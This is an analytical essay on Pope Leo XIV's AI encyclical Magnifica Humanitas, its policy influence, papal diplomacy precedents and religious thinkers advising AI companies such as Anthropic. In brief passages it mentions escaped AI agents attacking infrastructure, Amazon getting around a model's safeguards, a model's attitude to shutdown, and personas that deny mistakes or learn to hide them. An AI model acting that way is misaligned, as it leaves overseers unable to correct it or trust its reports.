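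An alignment researcher might reply that a machine a few people control is still safer than one nobody controls. Leo can accept this, since he argues only that alignment is insufficient. Moral disagreement is a harder problem for him. A public debate in Texas would probably produce a different code from one in Sweden, and in China the Communist Party could decide the result beforehand. The Church also takes sides in these disagreements. Leo told the politicians in August that no ideology should dictate the values in AI systems, and in the same address he asked them to promote policies that strengthen marriage. A secular critic could call that an ideology. By Leo's own reasoning, the Church may argue for its values in the debate but has no right to decide the outcome.

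Leo's answer to concentrated power is participation and subsidiarity (paragraphs 108–109). Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions should be made at the most local level able to make them well. A school can decide whether its pupils use a chatbot, and a town can judge a planned data centre. For frontier AI, the principle often favours national or international decisions, because towns cannot test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and an escaped AI agent can attack computers anywhere. Both sides of the US argument over pre-emption, in which a national law stops states from making their own rules, could cite subsidiarity, because the states are closer to the people affected and the federal government has more of the expertise.

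In paragraph 110 Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed". In October he linked the word to autonomous weapons, but also to police lists of suspects and border databases, which can reduce a person to a piece of data. He wants people to keep effective, informed and responsible control over every decision that affects life, liberty or the use of force. The word "informed" matters because an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds has formal control but may not know enough to refuse.

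Paragraphs 201–203 discuss the crisis of multilateralism. This crisis is a serious problem for the encyclical's own proposals, because under subsidiarity the largest risks fall to international bodies, and those bodies are weak. In October, Leo called the lack of effective institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge. He said that people already know many of the ethical principles and need institutions to apply them, with "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". He may overestimate how much people agree. Most governments accept that AI should respect human dignity, but they have no common view on whether a company may build a system that improves itself.

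The passages on power leave most of the practical questions to others:

| What Leo asks for | What a legislator would still have to decide |
|---|---|
| Independent oversight (106) | Who appoints and pays the overseers, and whether they may inspect unreleased models |
| Open debate on AI's ethical code (107) | Who takes part, and whether the result binds the company |
| Subsidiarity (108–109) | Which decisions towns and states keep |
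| "Disarmed" AI (110) | Which police and border uses to ban along with autonomous weapons |
| Effective international institutions (64, 201–203) | Whether to strengthen the UN or build a new body, and what it may do to a company that refuses |

Popes usually leave such questions to lay people, who know more about them. Leaving them open also makes the text easier to endorse, because an executive can sincerely praise independent oversight and still oppose every bill that would create it.

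### How the teaching reaches policymakers

An encyclical has no legal force outside the Church, so its effect on policy depends on readers acting on it in their own jobs. Bishops' conferences, the national assemblies of Catholic bishops, spread the text in their countries. CBCEW's *Magnifica humanitas*, a web page from the bishops of England and Wales, offers the encyclical with a video and infographics from the Holy See. The page is for teaching rather than lobbying, though it may prepare churchgoers for a later campaign.

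Some Catholic bishops lobby policymakers on AI. The EU's bishops have an office in Brussels, which responded to the European Commission's consultation on AI in 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In June 2025, committee chairmen of the US bishops' conference wrote to Congress with principles for AI policy. A detailed comment on a draft law is a better way to influence its wording than a sermon, and researchers can later compare the comment with the final text.

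On 21 August 2026, Leo addressed the International Catholic Legislators Network at its seventeenth annual meeting, which was about AI. He told the legislators that their task was to guide innovation wisely, not to prevent it. Good laws, he said, encourage scientific creativity while protecting human rights, shielding users from exploitation, defending privacy, requiring transparency and strengthening democratic institutions. He also warned that poorer countries could come to depend on richer ones for technology.

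These aims are sensible, but none is specific to the most capable models. A politician could vote for a privacy bill and believe he had done what the pope asked, while companies trained and released frontier models as before. Campaigners who want mandatory testing would have to persuade these legislators that "oversight" includes it.

The Holy See's diplomats have so far mostly offered to talk. In July, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Holy See's secretary of state, signed a message to the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva. It assured the summit of the Holy See's "presence and openness to dialogue", according to the Catholic Herald. The message also said that the encyclical came about after Leo listened to engineers, political leaders, parents and teachers, and that troubling accounts of misused algorithms had moved him. It introduced the encyclical politely but gave delegates no proposal to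 negotiate.

Catholic universities and the Church's more than 200,000 schools influence policy more slowly, through their students, and nobody will be able to measure their effect for years. Scholars at Villanova, the American university where Leo studied mathematics, published comments on the encyclical when it came out, and a student who reads it there this year might be drafting legislation in the 2030s.

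The press reaches far more people than any of these, but reduces the argument to a few lines. The Associated Press reported that the encyclical called for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good rather than profit. This summary is accurate but omits paragraph 107, the part that sets the encyclical apart from many other appeals. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* reported the October address to Catholic readers, but such outlets mainly reach people who already follow the pope.

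### Endorsements and decisions

The encyclical has attracted attention, the first grade of influence. The Catholic Herald reported acclaim "beyond Christian circles" and named Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, the US vice president, JD Vance, and Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, among those who had engaged with the pope and the document. Carney and Vance are both Catholics, so their engagement is weak evidence of reach beyond the Church. Both make policy decisions, and Vance sits on the Super Intelligence Force, but neither is known to have changed a policy because of the text.

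By August, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed the encyclical, as McLellan reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*. Their direct influence is limited, since Gates no longer runs Microsoft and the congressman has one of 435 votes in the House. Their support could still help, for instance if the congressman used the encyclical to recruit Catholic colleagues for a bill.

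After the October meeting, the physicist Max Tegmark praised the Vatican's moral leadership, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting and has campaigned for years to slow the development of powerful AI. He already agreed with Leo about the need for oversight, so his praise is not evidence that Leo changed anyone's mind.

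In September, Norway's prime minister, Finland's president and other leaders published a statement whose wording suggests papal influence. They asked for independent evaluation and a possible international institution, four months after Leo had called for independent oversight and stronger international bodies. The leaders may have welcomed the pope's support, but they would probably have written a similar text without it. Campaigners had asked for much the same before Leo did, and the Hugging Face attack in July explains the statement's timing better. Norway and Finland are also historically Lutheran countries.

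Leo's request on autonomous weapons is a clearer test of the Church's influence, because he made it on 30 October to the states about to meet in Geneva, encouraging them to take concrete steps towards a ban. Three weeks later they agreed only that experts would draft a text whose legal status remains open. Six of the seven governments that led the push for a treaty represent historically Catholic countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Panama). This is weak evidence of the Church's influence, because several of them had worked for a treaty long before Leo became pope. Catholic countries also ignore the Holy See when they feel threatened, as Poland and Lithuania did when they recently left the landmine treaty, to which the Holy See belongs.

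No religious body appears in the published accounts of how White House officials revived Trump's AI safety order. Trump signed the order on 2 June, eight days after the encyclical came out, but the timing alone doesn't show that the pope influenced it.

Better evidence of the encyclical's influence would be a bill that adopted a demand few others make. If a bill required public participation in setting the values of AI models, and its sponsor cited paragraph 107, the encyclical would be a likely source. A bill that required only safety testing would be much weaker evidence, since dozens of organisations have asked for that.

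### How long *Rerum Novarum* took

*Rerum Novarum* is the best precedent because Leo XIV chose it and it concerned a new technology's effect on power. Leo XIII rejected socialism and defended private property, but he also argued that workers could form associations, that the state should protect them, and that a wage must be enough to support a frugal and well-behaved worker. Employers at the time often held that any wage a worker accepted was fair.

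Some labour laws that people associate with *Rerum Novarum* predate it. Germany introduced compulsory health insurance for workers in 1883, eight years before the encyclical. Pope Pius XI later gave the encyclical much of the credit for the growth of labour law, but he was judging his own institution's work, and unions, socialist parties and frightened employers also contributed.

A papal encyclical may have shaped the wording of an Australian wage ruling. In 1907 a judge, H. B. Higgins, had to decide whether a maker of harvesting machines paid fair wages. He set a minimum for an unskilled labourer with a family, and said it should provide "frugal comfort". *Rerum Novarum*, published 16 years earlier, had the phrase "reasonable and frugal comfort" in the English translation then in use. Higgins was not Catholic (his father was a Methodist minister), and historians disagree about whether he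 took the words from the pope, but the match is more specific than a general concern for workers. If he did borrow the phrase, the encyclical influenced a standard that guided Australian wages for decades.

The encyclical's influence on law is easier to trace in the United States. John A. Ryan, a priest who had studied *Rerum Novarum* at his seminary, published *A Living Wage* in 1906. He applied the pope's principle to American cities and put a living wage for a family there at no less than $600 a year. He then drafted a minimum wage law for women and children, which Minnesota passed in 1913. In 1919 a committee of US bishops issued a programme, also written by Ryan, that included a legal minimum wage. The Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage law for women in 1923 but reversed its position in 1937. A national minimum wage followed in 1938, 47 years after the encyclical, though the Great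 Depression probably did more than the encyclical to bring it about.

Even a 16-year delay would be far too long for frontier AI. That is twice the time since OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. Leo XIV has some advantages over Leo XIII. His text was available worldwide within hours, and Catholic legislators discussed AI with him three months later. But in Leo XIII's time, millions of Catholic workers stood to gain from higher wages and could join a union or strike. The people who would benefit most from safer frontier models are harder to organise, because most of them don't know they are at risk.

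Ryan's career also suggests that the Church lacks people who can turn its teaching on AI into law. He knew the doctrine, could do the economics and was willing to draft a bill. The new commission could look for people who can do the same for independent oversight, such as specifying which tests a model must pass and who may see the results. Without them, legislators will fill the gaps in the encyclical with proposals from the best-funded lobbyists.

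### Objections to the Church's role

Many people will question the Catholic Church's authority to give advice on accountability. Bishops in many countries moved abusive priests between parishes and hid the evidence. The pope holds supreme legislative, executive and judicial power in the Vatican, which leaves little room for independent oversight. Prominent members of the commission that Pope Francis set up to protect children resigned, complaining of resistance inside the Vatican or a lack of transparency.

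Leo acknowledges the Church's failures in paragraphs 86–89, shortly before discussing private control of infrastructure. Acknowledging them makes him less open to the charge of hypocrisy, though it is worth much less than reform. A better reply to that charge is that the abuse scandal supports his argument. The Church had high moral standards and was sure of its good intentions, but it still failed to police itself. Newspapers, courts and public inquiries exposed what bishops had concealed. An AI company that promises to supervise itself is asking for the kind of trust the Church once did. But the Church's moral authority depends on whether people listen, and victims of abuse and their families have good reason not to.

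Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, has criticised the encyclical's economics. He has long argued that fears of mass unemployment from new technology are mistaken, because when machines make a product more cheaply, customers spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. On this view, rules that slow AI also slow the growth that pays for higher wages and better medicine.

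Atkinson's argument is strong on long-run averages, and two centuries of rising employment support it. It is weaker on who gains and how soon. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Workers did gain later, but many had died by then. Past experience is also a weaker guide if AI can do the new jobs as well as the old ones. Leo accepts that innovation brings benefits, and in paragraph 161 he treats access to them as a matter of justice. Atkinson's criticism has little bearing on the argument in paragraph 107, because a technology could make everyone richer and still leave a few people to decide what it treats as right and wrong.

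The Church's reach outside Catholicism is uneven. It seems fairly good among other Christians. Hatch (2026), in *A Baptist reading of Pope Leo’s Magnifica Humanitas*, analyzed the text at length in a Baptist news outlet, although Baptists reject the pope's authority. The non-Catholic majority in the United States can also accept most of the text's argument about power without accepting any doctrine, because that argument relies on accountability and fairness. The Church can do very little in China, where the state supervises legal religious activity.

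Catholics do not always follow a pope's lead on policy. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after Francis published *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Among people who had heard of it, liberals were more concerned about climate change and conservatives were less concerned. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical tended to rate the pope as less credible on climate change. They seem to have resolved the conflict between their church and their politics by trusting the pope less. AI does not yet divide Americans along party lines as climate change does, and many of Trump's supporters want regulation. Leo therefore currently has a better chance of persuading conservatives than Francis had. He could lose that advantage if either party made opposing AI rules a test of loyalty.

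## Whether moral appeals should address rulers or institutions

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV mostly asked for laws, independent oversight and stronger international bodies. One objection that soon followed was that he had picked the wrong audience. On this view, Leo should appeal personally to the presidents and chief executives who control AI, as a medieval pope would have addressed a prince. The argument has four premises:

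- A few people make the decisions that matter most.
- New laws and institutions need those same people's consent.
- They will listen to the Church even when they ignore the United Nations.
- An appeal to conscience can change what a leader does.

Medieval popes could punish princes as well as appeal to them, which makes the medieval comparison less encouraging. Innocent III suspended most church services in England in 1208 and excommunicated King John the next year. John submitted in 1213, when he also faced a French invasion. Leo has no comparable sanctions and made his case "with words and words alone", as *How I Learned to Fear AI* (2026) puts it. Even the medieval penalties did little against a useful weapon. In 1139 a Church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but Christian princes went on using them for centuries.

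### How well the premises hold

A few people largely decide when companies train and release frontier models. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic and the White House clashed over Fable, a version of the Mythos model with extra safeguards, in a dispute that involved two companies and a handful of officials. Amazon, the other company, had found a way around some of the safeguards, and the White House considered Anthropic's response unsatisfactory, according to a column by Ross Douthat of the New York Times quoted in *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026).

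Many more people are responsible for the more ordinary harms from AI. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* describes hidden systems that affect people's credit, jobs and medical care, often with no way to challenge the result. Thousands of banks, employers and hospitals choose to use such systems, so a pope who persuaded five chief executives would do little for someone whose bank had wrongly refused her a loan.

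New AI rules don't always need the consent of national leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #170* (2026) that Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires AI developers to submit to third-party audits, around the time Trump cancelled the signing of his AI safety order in May. The bill passed four months before six companies promised Trump voluntary audits. The European Union has not waited for the White House either. But a treaty restraining American and Chinese developers would need both governments, so the most ambitious proposals do depend on national leaders' consent.

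The Church gets a hearing in places where the UN does not. The Trump administration voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, but its ambassador to the Holy See said the encyclical "contributes meaningfully" to the debate. He then turned to arguments for innovation, according to Mowshowitz's *RTMH* (2026), a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the encyclical. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* argues that millions of people want leadership on AI that their governments are not providing, and that Leo missed a chance to offer it.

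Silicon Valley seems less receptive. Creative Good (2026), a newsletter, quotes a New York Times report from A.G.I. House, a mansion where AI enthusiasts meet. People there agreed that the encyclical would have little effect on their industry, and wondered whether the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem". Guilhot (2026) argues in *Brève théologie politique de l'intelligence artificielle* that large technology companies claim an almost divine authority for their language models and are building a rival source of moral guidance. If he is right, some executives will see the pope as a competitor.

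The premise that conscience can move these leaders is the hardest to test. Fear for themselves and their countries might move them more. If so, Leo left out a useful argument. John-Clark Levin points out in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical* that the encyclical does not explicitly mention catastrophic risk. The Vatican's doctrinal note of January 2025 did mention it.

### Why critics prefer institutions

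The history of the Church's teaching on war supports the critics. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas set out when a war could be just, but CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that this was only moral doctrine until princes, parliaments and international law gave it force and rivals accepted it.

An AI executive faces the same problem with rivals, because a company that slows down alone may let another take the lead. At the encyclical's launch, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that AI companies work within "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", as Shlomit Wagman (2026) reports.

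Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause works only if the heads of five companies all keep to it, and that a papal appeal has an 80% chance of persuading each of them. If they decide independently, the chance of persuading all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the appeal would probably fail to secure the pause.

The chance that a moral appeal succeeds depends on what the leaders want. If each would rather race whatever the others do, the appeal has to change what they value. But leaders who would each slow down provided the others did mainly lack trust, which a respected outsider could help to build by speaking to all of them at once. The industry's public split over whether to slow down suggests that it has leaders of both kinds. Even the willing ones would need someone with access to data centres to check that their rivals were complying, and a pope does not have that access.

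Leaders also change, so a promise that depends on one person's conscience lasts only as long as that person stays in charge and keeps the same view. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. An executive whose scruples cost the company money may have to answer to investors too, although some investors press for caution.

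A moral appeal that persuades a leader to use his power well still leaves him with that power. According to Wagman, Amodei has said that AI leaders, including himself, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future. A leader's good intentions also may not reach the rest of the company. *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* cites Wells Fargo's fictitious bank accounts and Volkswagen's emissions cheating as examples of organisations violating their own stated values. In both cases, outsiders had to step in to stop the misconduct.

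Some critics want Leo to address a different audience. Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026) complains that he is less clear than Francis was about who can mobilise against the companies. Francis tried to strengthen unions and popular movements. Such groups could also make an appeal to a ruler more effective. For example, the churchgoers who visited Spencer Bachus about poor countries' debts were both his fellow Christians and his voters.

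### Leo and Trump

Leo is the first American pope, but he has a poor relationship with President Trump. The relationship began politely in May 2025, when Vance attended Leo's inaugural Mass and gave him an invitation from Trump to visit the White House. That September, Leo questioned whether people who opposed abortion but accepted the "inhuman treatment of immigrants" in the United States were really pro-life. Trump's press secretary rejected that description of how immigrants were treated.

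New Lines Magazine notes that by 2026 Leo and Trump had also clashed publicly over the war with Iran. According to The Forward, Leo has used sermons and statements to counter American leaders directly, including Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth. Leo wrote in the encyclical that it was "not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to AI, which Fortune (2026) called another flash point with the Trump administration.

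These disputes make it harder for Trump to give way on AI, since he would seem to be conceding to a critic. If Leo said less about migrants and war in the hope that Trump would listen to him on AI, he would be abandoning people who are suffering now for an uncertain gain, and he would probably lose the trust of those who admire him for speaking out.

Better relations with the pope might not change Trump's policy. In May he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to The Daily Beast. Competition with China gives the United States a national incentive that would remain even if the pope were more tactful.

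Leo's policy proposals also annoyed people close to the administration. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #171* (2026), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, called the encyclical "an extremely political document" that promoted European-style regulation. He also predicted that Americans would forget it within a day. A purely moral appeal might have given such critics less to attack, but it might also have been easier for them to ignore because it would not have threatened anything they wanted to do.

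Vance, a Catholic with a seat on the Super Intelligence Force, looks like a better person to approach. He said that what he had read of the encyclical sounded profound, but so far he has only praised it. Leo could find out whether Vance would do more by privately making a specific request, such as that the task force set a deadline for the companies' auditors to finish their work.

### The Holy See's weak position in China

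An appeal that restrained only American companies would confirm Washington's fears of losing its lead in AI, so the pope would also have to persuade Beijing. He has much less influence there, because the Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing and Catholics make up less than 1% of China's population.

The Vatican's main agreement with Beijing, signed in 2018, gives the pope a say in who becomes a bishop in China, though its text is secret. In April 2023 the Chinese authorities installed a bishop in Shanghai without the pope's consent, and Francis accepted the appointment three months later. The two sides renewed the agreement in 2024 for four years. If Beijing will not reliably consult the pope about his own bishops, it is unlikely to take his advice on a technology it considers vital to national power. The agreement also gives Leo a reason to be careful, because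 Chinese Catholics could suffer if he publicly rebuked Xi.

Pope Leo's arguments may persuade fewer people in China. CEPA places the encyclical in a Western tradition of individual dignity, democratic participation and oversight by civil society, and notes that China develops AI on different premises. An argument about avoiding a loss of control would probably be more persuasive there than one about democratic debate, since the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a system that nobody can control.

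The Vatican might have more success in China by working through scientists. In 2017 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences invited Huang Jiefu, a former deputy health minister who had led China's transplant reforms, to a meeting on organ trafficking. Critics said the invitation lent respectability to a system that had taken organs from executed prisoners. A meeting on AI could draw similar criticism, but it would put the Vatican in touch with experts whom Chinese officials consult.

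### Four papal approaches to rulers

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States imposed a naval blockade on Cuba after finding Soviet nuclear missiles there. On 25 October Pope John XXIII broadcast an appeal for peace that named neither side. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, and Félix Morlion, a Belgian priest, had helped arrange it through contacts with both governments. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, put the appeal on its front page the next day, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced he would withdraw the missiles.

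Khrushchev later told Cousins that he valued the pope's appeal. But he had already turned back most of the ships carrying weapons before the broadcast, and he obtained an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove missiles from Turkey. Those concessions and the fear of nuclear war explain his decision well without the appeal. The front-page coverage suggests that the appeal was useful to him, perhaps because it let him present a retreat as a service to peace. The evidence supports the view that the appeal made a small contribution at most.

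**The Beagle Channel, 1978–84.** Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands near the southern tip of South America. Argentina rejected an arbitration ruling in Chile's favour and prepared to invade in December 1978. Its military rulers called off the attack at the last moment, after Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy. Cardinal Antonio Samoré then flew between the two capitals, and on 8 January 1979 both governments formally asked the pope to mediate and promised not to use force.

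This is the strongest of the four cases. The decision followed the offer within hours, and both governments accepted in writing. A storm had delayed the Argentine fleet, and the United States was also urging restraint, so the pope may not have been the only cause. It helped that both countries were overwhelmingly Catholic. A settlement still took six years. Argentina did not accept the pope's 1980 proposal, and agreed to a treaty only after it had lost the Falklands War and replaced its military government with an elected one.

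In 2003, John Paul II tried to prevent the Iraq war by sending Cardinal Roger Etchegaray to Saddam Hussein in February and Cardinal Pio Laghi to George W. Bush on 5 March. Laghi was a former Vatican ambassador in Washington and a friend of the Bush family, so the pope had very good access. The invasion began about two weeks later. Laghi said afterwards that he had the impression the Americans had already decided. Bush respected the pope, and gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom the following year, but did not change a policy to which he was committed.

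**The United States and Cuba, 2014.** Pope Francis wrote to Barack Obama and Raúl Castro in the summer of 2014 and urged them to resolve humanitarian questions, including the cases of prisoners. The Vatican hosted their negotiators that autumn. In December the two presidents announced that they would restore diplomatic relations, and both thanked Francis. Their officials had already been talking secretly since June 2013, a year before his letters, but he probably helped them reach an agreement, since each side could make its promises in front of a witness that the other trusted.

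Cuba also shows how quickly a new leader can reverse an agreement. Obama could not end the trade embargo without Congress, and Trump began tightening the restrictions again in 2017.

The four famous cases suggest that popes have more influence when leaders already want a way out. Khrushchev, Obama and Castro did, and Bush did not. Argentina's rulers are harder to classify, since they were close to invading but took the pope's offer when it came. Four cases cannot show how often papal appeals work, however. Benedict XV sent the warring governments a peace proposal in 1917, and the fighting went on for more than a year. Pius XII broadcast an appeal in August 1939, and Germany invaded Poland a week later.

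By this standard, AI executives who say they would like to slow down are good candidates for a moral appeal. However, a ruler can call off a war with one decision, whereas AI developers would have to keep refusing to race month after month while rivals earned money from each new model.

### What to ask of a ruler

The two strategies can interfere with each other. A pope who publicly denounces a president may lose the chance to advise him privately. Flattering chief executives as the people who hold humanity's future may strengthen their claim to decide it, a claim the pope objects to in the encyclical.

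Leo seems to think he can address both. LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, quotes him telling Spain's parliament that "alongside technical solutions and legal reforms, a moral renewal is also needed". Mowshowitz first read the encyclical as a call for regulation, but after corresponding with Levin he concluded that Leo was mainly asking people to voluntarily resist their incentives. Mowshowitz thinks such appeals can lay the groundwork for change, but that changing incentives also takes coordination and well-designed rules.

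A pope could combine the two approaches by asking rulers for decisions that bind them later. In 1979 Argentina and Chile promised in writing not to use force, and the promise survived several changes of president in Buenos Aires. The Cuban opening rested mostly on one president's executive decisions, and it did not last. For AI, this suggests asking Altman or Amodei to support a law requiring independent testing, which would still apply after they had left. Asking them to be careful would achieve less, even if they agreed. An executive who fears being undercut may also find the law easier to accept, because it would apply to competitors too.

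John XXIII used both approaches within six months. He appealed to Kennedy and Khrushchev in October 1962, and in April 1963 his encyclical *Pacem in Terris* called for a public authority able to deal with worldwide problems. Governments have never created one. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on a direct communications link that June and a partial ban on nuclear tests that summer. Both agreements were narrower than his proposal and easier for two frightened governments to accept.

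### In a sudden crisis

A direct appeal suits a sudden crisis better than an institutional proposal, because rulers may have only hours to decide. If an AI agent shut down power stations in the United States and China, and each government suspected the other, their leaders might feel pressure at home to retaliate, even with the planned incident channel. A public appeal from the pope could make it easier for both to wait. The Holy See's lack of diplomatic relations with Beijing need not rule this out, since it had none with the Soviet Union in 1962 either.

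A mediator after an AI attack would have a harder job than John XXIII had in 1962, when both governments knew whose missiles were in Cuba and American aircraft could photograph their removal. The two governments might not know who was responsible for the attack or whether the agent was still running. A cardinal could carry messages between them but could not answer those questions. The Vatican would need to find scientists whom both sides trusted before the crisis. It would also need a specific request ready, such as shutting down a named model while investigators from both countries examined it. If the leaders agreed, they would soon need an institution to decide when it was safe to switch the model back on.

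## Religious advice to AI companies, and company influence on religious bodies

Leo XIV has made his case to AI executives mostly in public, but executives and clergy have also met privately for about ten years. Religious bodies now deal with AI companies mainly by holding closed-door talks, collecting signatures on pledges, and advising on how a chatbot should behave. Companies use the same contacts to influence the churches.

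### Private talks in Rome

The Minerva Dialogues are closed-door conferences between Vatican officials and technology leaders. They began in about 2016 and take their name from a Dominican church in Rome. Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican culture official, helped organise them. Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026) names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the participants.

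According to Fox Business' *Pope Leo*, the participants at first mostly discussed the promise of digital technology and later turned to political polarisation and AI. The Vatican was pushing for a binding treaty on AI. Some chief executives hoped to avoid one, and several companies preferred voluntary guidelines.

Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke at the encyclical's launch, called the dialogues "productive" in an article for Durham University (2026). She may be right, since an executive can admit worries in private that he would not share with reporters or investors. But outsiders cannot tell what promises anyone made or kept. Access doesn't guarantee results even on easy matters. In 2016 Pope Francis told Schmidt he could use help with a Vatican YouTube channel for young people. Google staff spent several weeks at the Vatican and grew frustrated with its bureaucracy, and the channel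 never appeared.

### The Rome Call and what its signatories did next

In early 2019 Microsoft asked Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, who then led the Pontifical Academy for Life, to meet its president, Brad Smith. Fox Business reports that Paglia's staff warned him that Smith "wants the Vatican's stamp of approval". Paglia and Smith's talks led to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, published in February 2020, whose signatories pledge to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft and IBM signed at the start and Cisco in 2024, but by mid-2025 Google and OpenAI had not. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in January 2023, and leaders of Asian religions, including Buddhism and Hinduism, signed in Hiroshima in July 2024.

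The Rome Call has no auditor, deadlines or penalties, so the only way to judge it is by what the companies did afterwards. In June 2020, just over three months after signing, IBM told Congress that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software and that it opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. This fits the Rome Call's principles, but a police officer had murdered George Floyd two weeks earlier, and the protests that followed explain the timing much better. In 2023 IBM agreed to build the British Home Office a system that included facial recognition. The company said this was not mass surveillance.

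Microsoft's record is also mixed. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company investigated, and in September it cut off some of the unit's services. Smith, who had helped create the Rome Call, announced the decision and thanked the Guardian for its reporting. Microsoft's promise on privacy had not prevented the practice, and the company acted only after journalists exposed it.

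There is no public evidence that any company has cancelled or delayed a product because of the Rome Call. The pledge could still help an employee object to a project, since she can quote her employer's promise. But its principles are too general to settle most decisions about frontier AI. For example, a company could honestly call itself transparent and responsible while training a model it did not know how to control.

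### Anthropic's guests

Anthropic has sought more specific advice from religious thinkers. In October 2025 a colleague emailed Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, to introduce him to Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who was "looking for Catholic voices". Camosy contacted Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, and in December Green visited the company with Brendan McGuire, a Silicon Valley priest and former engineer. When Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026, it listed Green, McGuire and Bishop Tighe among the outside commenters.

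In late March the company invited about 15 Christian leaders to its San Francisco headquarters for two days. They came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business, according to The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). One was Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame. She had met technology leaders at a closed Vatican meeting the previous autumn, as Newport recounts in *The Pope vs. Silicon Valley*.

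Anthropic's staff asked how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of self-harm. They also discussed what attitude Claude should take to being shut down, and whether it could be a "child of God". The guests spent most of their discussion time with the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models.

Green also described discussions of "bad" personas in Claude that deny their mistakes or blame the user. Some religious leaders proposed something like confession, in which Claude could admit an error and receive forgiveness. Green reasoned that models learn from internet text, which contains little forgiveness. The idea also has a practical basis, because developers who penalise a model whenever it admits a mistake may teach it to hide mistakes.

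The guests left without a clear idea of what would happen next. Green told Scientific American, in *The pope is warning about AI*, that everyone in the meeting he attended was keen to listen but unsure how to use what they had heard.

### How advice could enter a model's training

A written statement of values affects a model only if developers use it in training. In a method Anthropic published in 2022, the model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. Developers use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, and train the first model to produce answers that score well.

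Suppose a priest persuades Anthropic to add a line to Claude's constitution saying that Claude should comfort mourners but not impersonate the dead. Developers could generate thousands of conversations in which a mourner asks Claude to talk as if it were his dead mother, have the model revise its answers in light of the new line, and give higher scores to answers that follow it. They would then test the model on requests it had not seen before.

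Advisers could therefore influence the text, the practice conversations, the scoring or the tests. Outsiders can see changes to the text most easily, but these may have the least effect, because a new line is only one of many in a 29,000-word document. A good test could matter more. If Anthropic tested how every new model treats mourners, it would notice when a later change undid the priest's work.

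### What changed

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hoped the talks might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests. It reported no change to the constitution from the March meeting.

Anthropic reported one experiment that came out of a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. The participants had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its own ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude often used it just before consequential actions, and misaligned behaviour became markedly less common on several internal tests.

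This is the best evidence so far that such advice can affect a frontier model, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave no figures. It also did not yet know whether the reminder itself helped or Claude simply benefited from pausing. Testing a version of the tool that returned an irrelevant sentence would help separate the two explanations. The company did not say that it had put the tool into any product.

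Even very good advice about Claude's character does not address larger decisions, such as whether to train the next model and when to release it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected that participants in these conversations take building such systems for granted. "We need to question whether we want to be building these things at all," Baker said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026).

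### The New York roundtable

In late April 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on problems such as extremism and human trafficking, arranged it. Sikh, Hindu, Baha'i and Greek Orthodox organisations and the Mormon church sent representatives.

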